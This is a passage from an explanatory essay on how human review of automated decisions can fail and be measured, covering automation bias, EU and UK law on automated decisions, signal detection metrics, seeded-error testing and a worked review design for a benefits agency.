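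The weaker version is more persuasive. It is hard to see how a doctor showed a Cigna patient respect by signing the denial in about a second without opening the file. But a reviewer who listens to people must also be able to change the result, so a reviewer who is there to protect people's dignity still needs causal power and epistemic access.

Accountability depends on similar conditions. Crootof and colleagues accept that an organisation may legitimately hold a person responsible for a decision if that person had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these, the reviewer is closer to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

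So the list is an answer to Green only if an organisation says in advance which role its reviewer plays. If the benefits agency tells the public that Ines prevents false accusations, it can't later defend a low catch rate by saying claimants appreciate a human signature.

### What presence buys without accuracy

People seem to value a human presence whether or not it improves decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict strangers' maths test results from short profiles. For each prediction, the students could get a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers made the two recommendations almost identical and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

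Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendation unchanged. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points. They also reported more confidence in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that the students were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and tended to change it by less when they did. It concludes that the students failed to act as an emergency brake. A likely reason is that they had only the short profile to go on. If a pupil did far better than the profile suggested, the profile would have misled both the student and the model.

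That makes the experiment a hard test of oversight, since the students had little epistemic access and no expertise in the task. A reviewer with access to the pupils' past exam papers might have done much better. But the students' preference for the adjustable version didn't depend on whether their adjustments helped. So an organisation could get people to use a machine more by letting them change its output, even if their changes made the results worse.

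A person's presence may reassure the people affected by decisions just as easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. They rated algorithms' decisions as less fair than human judges' decisions, but the gap disappeared when a judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

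The researchers also varied how thoroughly the judge reviewed the case, and even a brief review closed the gap. The gap closed completely among white participants and conservatives but only partially among Black liberals. According to the abstract for a seminar on the work (Hermstrüwer, 2026), Black participants rated these hybrid courts as less fair than white participants did.

Perceived fairness has some value, because people may be more willing to accept a ruling they consider fair. But these participants were judging descriptions of a procedure and had no way of knowing whether the judge caught the algorithm's errors, so their approval isn't evidence of a control. If a two-minute review reassures the public as much as a two-hour one, a court that cares mainly about its reputation also has no reason to pay for the longer one.

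Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight could make a flawed procedure look legitimate. *Humanwashing* (2026) gives the example of a British white paper that contrasts chatbots, which it describes as needing little human oversight, with a healthcare system that makes triage recommendations to a person. This implies that the person makes the second system safe, and *Humanwashing* objects that policymakers rarely examine what such oversight involves.

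### When does the law treat a decision as automated?

Regulators and courts have to tell good human review from bad if the public can't. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

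In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by asking an employee to click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the ruling as depending on whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score. If it did, Article 22 can apply even when a person had real power to decide otherwise, as when a lender's staff nearly always refuse applicants with low scores.

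It is harder to say how a regulator should recognise such cases. According to Green, European data-protection authorities in 2018 and the UK's Information Commissioner in 2020 warned in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. High agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion but a poor test, as the approval rates for coding agents showed. A legal limit on agreement could even do harm. If a regulator capped agreement at 95% and the machine was right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would have to overturn at least four correct decisions in every 100 to comply.

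The EDPS suggests, as a more cautious approach, that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is acting on its own and put effective oversight in place. It says that it is not interpreting the law. With this presumption, nobody has to prove that a particular employee accepted a recommendation without thinking.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. But if such a decision has a significant effect on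 someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention.

The British test therefore determines which safeguards a claimant gets. If Ines saw only a yearly total, her approval would hardly count as meaningful. If she opened every payroll record but still missed most of the double counts, her involvement could well count as meaningful, and claimants might lose the right to a second review by a person. A test of involvement can exclude rubber-stamping, but it can't establish that a reviewer does the job well.

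### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act requires more of human oversight than the GDPR does. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission expects 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk.

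As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the Act requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

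*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that Article 14 is about being able to override the machine, not just being present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person can take part in every decision without providing any oversight in the Act's sense, and that a supervisor who isn't involved in each case but can monitor the system and step in may protect people better. Ines's agency might do more good by having someone investigate why so many accusations involve employers who filed twice.

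Sterz and colleagues find that the Act covers most of their conditions. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding it to epistemic access. They also find that the list in Article 14 omits understanding the system's inputs, which Ines needs. The list covers intentions only slightly, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. An agency that paid Ines a bonus for money recovered could defeat the control without clearly breaching any item on the list.

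None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. McClune complains that companies have to comply without anyone telling them how, or exactly who the overseer should be.

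### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it does so usefully, because the article requires developers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it.

Making people aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* mentions a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee-ligament injuries from scans, which attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias. Warning those clinicians about the bias would not have given them more time or clearer scans.

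The Act also places the explicit duty only on the developer, who can address some of the causes through the interface and the instructions. The organisation that uses the system can address others because it controls workload, training, shifts and penalties for disagreement, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that developers will treat their duty as a requirement to display a notice. The agency could then keep Ines on a ten-hour shift while her screen displayed a warning not to trust the system too much.

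They propose reading the two articles together. They argue that, since Article 14 requires effective oversight, developers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely, and organisations that use the systems should share the duty where they control the causes. This reading is sensible, but the text doesn't clearly compel a court to adopt it.

The Act exempts some systems in high-risk areas from these duties if the developer judges that they pose no significant risk. The developer makes this judgement before the product goes on sale, and no regulator checks it beforehand. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system intended only to support people may still lead them to defer to it.

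The Act's focus on automation bias alone could also lead developers to overcorrect. To avoid complaints about that bias, a developer could design a system that constantly encourages doubt. Reviewers would then reject more correct recommendations, which would harm the organisation and the people it makes decisions about. The cardiologists who overlooked about one in six correctly flagged cases of heart disease did so without any such encouragement.

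Enforcement will be difficult even if courts accept the broader reading. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, and sometimes the right decision is uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law might lead to yet another answer.

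Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that the best approach might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to adopt such a costly requirement. Courts will probably have to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records, including how long each decision took.

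Such records can reveal a bad reviewer more easily than they can confirm a good one. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy a duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible. If Ines's log shows 400 approvals in an hour, she can't have checked the payroll records. If it shows ten minutes for each letter, she had time to check them, but the agency still doesn't know how many double counts she missed.

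## How can review be made effective, and how can its effect be measured?

To find out how many double counts Ines misses, the agency has to give her some letters for which it already knows the right answer. It also has to decide what to measure. It probably already knows the share of letters she approves, but that figure is nearly useless by itself.

### What a rate of agreement hides

Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 outputs from a machine that is wrong in 5% of cases, and each overrides it 395 times.

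| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Correct outputs turned into errors | 95 | 345 |
| Final errors | 295 | 795 |

Both agree with the machine 96% of the time, but A removes 205 errors overall and B adds 295.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports a similar result from an experiment on screening proposals for a social-innovation prize. Evaluators agreed with an AI about 75% of the time whether or not it explained its recommendations, but they made better decisions without the explanations.

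An organisation therefore needs both the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate, because a reviewer can get a perfect score on either one by treating every letter the same way. Cancelling every letter stops all false accusations, while approving every letter means no correct one is cancelled.

### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, uses these two rates to measure how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and, separately, how readily the reviewer objects.

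The theory supposes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and that the reviewer objects when the impression is strong enough. Impressions of right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′. The reviewer's threshold for objecting lies somewhere along the same scale, and c is its distance above the midpoint between the curves. With q as the catch rate and r as the wrongful-override rate,

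**d′ = z(q) − z(r)**

**c = −½[z(q) + z(r)]**

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.01) is −2.33.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises many errors and objects | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Recognises few errors | 10% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Recognises many errors but rarely objects | 10% | 0.01% | 2.4 | 2.5 |

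Two of these reviewers catch only 10% of errors, but they need different help. The one who rarely objects could catch about 59% of errors, while wrongly changing 1.3% of correct outputs, by lowering the threshold for objecting to a c of 1.0. An employer should ask what this person stands to lose by disagreeing. The one who recognises few errors could reach a 60% catch rate only by wrongly changing about 21% of correct outputs. Only better evidence or more skill would help this person, because urging them to be more sceptical would lead them to change many outputs that were correct.

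A high c isn't a fault in itself when errors are rare. If a wrongful override costs k times as much as a missed error, and the machine is wrong with probability p, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

**c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′**

If 5% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a wrongful override, the best c for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors is about 1.1, close to the actual 1.0. For the reviewer who recognises few errors, the best c is 2.8, well above the actual 1.8, so this reviewer should object less often. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, the best c for the first reviewer falls to about 0.25. That reviewer would then catch 85% of errors and wrongly change 6% of correct outputs.

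The same calculation can be used to judge remedies. On findings where radiologists usually agree, the veterinary radiologists described earlier had a c of 0.57 if they recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 0.72 if they saw the AI's output at once. Their d′ was about 2 in both groups. Answering first may have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but it apparently didn't make them better at judging when to disagree.

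Real impressions may not follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is unstable when calculated from only a few errors. Reports should give the two rates first and use d′ and c as a guide to what has gone wrong.

### Testing with seeded errors

Rechecking a random sample of approved cases is a poor way to find missed errors when errors are rare. If one approved letter in 500 is wrong, an auditor who rechecks 1,000 letters will find about two. Seeding errors into reviewers' work solves this by giving them more errors to catch. Anthropic did this when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. Employers can also pay bonuses for catching seeded errors, but for measurement they only need to record what the reviewer did.

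An employer can create test errors by altering correct outputs or reusing old mistakes. Either way, the errors should resemble those the machine actually makes, in kind and difficulty. Otherwise, the catch rate won't measure how well reviewers catch errors in their real work.

The number of seeded errors also matters, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. A team that catches 30 of 50 has a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 46% to 72%, so its true rate could plausibly be 50% or 70%. If the team catches 120 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

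Measuring the wrongful-override rate doesn't require seeding, because most outputs are already correct. A second person can re-examine every override and count those that made a correct output wrong. Ten such overrides among 1,000 correct outputs would give a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### What airports have learned

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that America's aviation authority was about to give airport checkpoints a system that randomly displayed fictional threats, such as guns, on X-ray screens and recorded how staff responded. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed suggestions for people who monitored radar.

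*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button and learned at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again with the fictional threat removed, in case the bag also held a real one.

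Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 fictional threats each, provided screeners missed more than a tenth of the threats. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners, and the rest is chance. At one threat in every 34 bags, a screener sees 100 threats in about 3,400 bags. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. The standard formula relating reliability to test length implies that a screener would need about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

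The scores also predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This result is the best reason to think that seeded errors measure something useful. It needs repeating elsewhere, because an earlier study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

The precedent has limits. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic. Adding threats to images of passengers' bags measures only the catch rate. To measure false alarms, an airport has to insert complete images of bags, including some known to be harmless. Most importantly, these screeners were searching for threats themselves, not checking a machine's verdict, so the airport evidence supports the testing method but isn't evidence about automation bias.

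### The risks of seeding live work

A seeded letter that Ines approves could reach a claimant, whereas a fictional gun exists only on a screen. The agency must block every seeded letter before it is sent, and it should create these letters from closed cases under invented names so that no real claimant is waiting for a decision.

Seeding can also inflate the measured catch rate, because errors are easier to catch when they are more common. This helps while the seeding lasts, but the agency can't assume the same catch rate after it stops. Reviewers who see errors often may also lose trust in the machine and wrongly override it more, which is another reason to track both rates.

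Keeping the whole programme secret from staff would be a mistake. The airport screeners knew they were being monitored but not which threats were fictional, which seems both fair to them and sufficient for the test.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Regulators have asked for AI systems that explain their output, partly in the hope that explanations will help reviewers notice errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations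 marking the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

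Other studies also found that simple explanations had little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors were no more influenced by an AI's suggested dose when it came with an explanation. Their ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to whether it changed their prescriptions.

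Highlighting on an X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output but not why they matter. Language models can give written reasons, but these may be more persuasive than informative. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Harvard Business School experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some also saw its reasons. When the recommendation came with reasons, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, with no significant difference on objective criteria.

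The extra compliance did not improve decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment and found no gain in quality from adding reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the analysis, in which recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons, because the reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have kept. The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI. The panel's judgement is only a benchmark, since nobody yet knows which entries will succeed.

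The best evidence for written reasons comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

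Some of that advantage came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of cases right, than when it gave a plain answer, with 75% right. The researchers still found a benefit after adjusting for this, but not when they looked only at cases where the AI's versions were all right or all wrong. The reasoning also did not clearly help radiologists reject bad advice. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain answer.

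The clearest result comes from radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, ranked by likelihood. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

Explanations probably help most when the reader can check them. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, but someone evaluating an idea can't look up whether it is promising. The reviewer must also want to read the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers.

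### Can training prevent over-reliance?

In the trial already mentioned, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found that doctors with AI training reasoned less accurately after wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). People sometimes take this as evidence that training fails. All 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

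The errors could be elaborate. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a patient with drooping eyelids and the antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, citing as evidence an electrical muscle test that the doctors had never received.

Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 23 points.

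This shows that the course didn't make doctors immune to flawed advice. But as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Without the course, the drop might have been 25 points or the same 12. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice. The trial also compared flawed advice with good advice, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of flawed advice.

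Practising the task may be a better use of 20 hours than learning about AI. Schwaninger and Wales report that airport screeners improved with computer-based training that got harder as they got better. A benefits agency could do the same with old letters, telling reviewers after each one whether they had missed a double count. Nobody has shown that this reduces automation bias, but it does train the skill the job needs.

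### Showing how uncertain the answer is

Showing reviewers how uncertain the machine is about each case can help them decide which cases deserve more attention, whereas a general warning that the machine may be wrong applies equally to every case.

The strongest result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors with AI training and six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

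The rating came from averaging the judgments of three models from different families, not from ChatGPT, so the trial tested something closer to a second opinion than to a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. The rating would fail when all the models make the same mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

Showing reviewers the model's confidence may also help, but the evidence is weaker. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer and 37.5% when it gave only its probability of being right. In a revised analysis, the differences among the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers concluded that no single strategy works everywhere. The higher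 catch rate also doesn't show whether people who saw the probability rejected more correct answers.

### Less to review, and better evidence

The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over a session, so there is little evidence for this limit. A limit on cases per day is better justified, and an organisation can set one by timing some careful reviews and calculating how many fit into a day.

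Shorter hours don't make review work less dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, but no change to the interface resolved their doubt about whether their corrections mattered. The researchers attribute that doubt to the lack of a connection between a correction and what the system did next. The study was small and looked at the tutors' experience of the work, not at how many errors they caught.

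An organisation can also save attention by asking for fewer approvals, for example by sending people only the uncertain cases or letting a coding agent run harmless commands without asking. Anthropic's testers refused less often late in their sessions, which is weak evidence that this would help. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, offer a sensible way to choose which approvals to keep. They rate a system's risk by how independently it acts, whether people can reverse its actions, how visible its workings are and what could happen to patients. They also count every action the system could take if a safeguard failed, not just those it is supposed to take.

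For the approvals that remain, reviewers need evidence that the machine did not produce. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research which found that people can make worse decisions with AI when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a fraud officer starts with even odds, and a payroll record makes fraud four times as likely as innocence, or 80% likely. If the machine flags fraud based on the same record, the flag adds no new evidence. An officer who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and becomes 94% sure. The employer's original filings, or a phone call to the employer, would provide independent evidence.

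Of these remedies, independent evidence has the strongest logical support, as the example of the approver who sees only a summary showed. The trial with coloured lights suggests that it can also work in practice.

### Monitoring by the organisation that uses the system

A good result at launch may not last, because the machine changes with each update, experienced reviewers leave, and caseloads grow. The developer sees none of this, so the organisation that uses the system has to keep measuring. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs validating as part of the workflow, and want organisations to decide in advance which changes will require revalidation. Their framework comes from a review of the literature, existing rules and interviews with 18 experts, and they have not yet tested whether it reduces errors.

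At a minimum, a new model, a large rise in caseload or a change in how the screen presents the output should trigger a new test of the reviewers. The test should use the people who do the job. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes skin cancer research in which non-experts deferred to wrong AI advice, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors.

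### A review design for the benefits agency

Suppose the agency's system drafts 2,000 fraud letters a month, and 100 of them accuse an innocent claimant because the system counted a payroll filing twice. Ines and four colleagues review the letters. The figures that follow are invented, but an agency could replace them with its own.

- **Purpose:** The reviewers are there to stop letters based on double counts. No letter leaves until one of them approves it.
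- **Evidence:** The screen shows the employer's original filings beside the draft letter.
- **Workload:** A careful check takes ten minutes, so each reviewer handles about 20 letters a day, in a little under three and a half hours.
- **Seeded errors:** The agency adds 40 false accusations a month, half of them old double counts and half made by duplicating a filing in a closed case. The mailing system blocks them all, and reviewers learn the same day if they missed one.
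- **Overrides:** A second officer re-examines every cancelled letter.
- **Standard:** Reviewers must catch at least 80% of double counts and wrongly cancel no more than 2% of correct letters.

After five months the reviewers have seen 200 seeded errors. If they caught 172 or more, the whole 95% interval lies above 80% and the review meets its standard for catching errors. If they caught 148 or fewer, the whole interval lies below 80% and the review has failed. If they caught between 149 and 171, the result is inconclusive, and the agency should keep testing before it tells the public that the review prevents false accusations. It should not use these results to discipline anyone, because each reviewer has seen only about 40 seeded errors, far fewer than the airport needed to compare individuals.

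The agency also rechecks a random sample of 500 letters that it sent. If reviewers catch 86% of real double counts, about four of the 500 should be wrong. If the recheck finds 15, the seeded errors were easier to catch than the real ones, and the review has failed even though reviewers caught 172 seeded errors.

Suppose the reviewers catch only 120 of the 200 and wrongly cancel 1% of correct letters. Their d′ is 2.6, and the standard requires 2.9, so telling them to cancel more letters won't be enough. To look for the cause, the agency can give them another set of closed cases with the payroll filings but no draft letter. If they now find 85% of the double counts, the letter is misleading them, and they should see the filings first. If they still find 60%, they need better training or clearer records. Until a new test meets the standard, the agency should stop sending letters in cases where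 an employer has filed twice for the same month.
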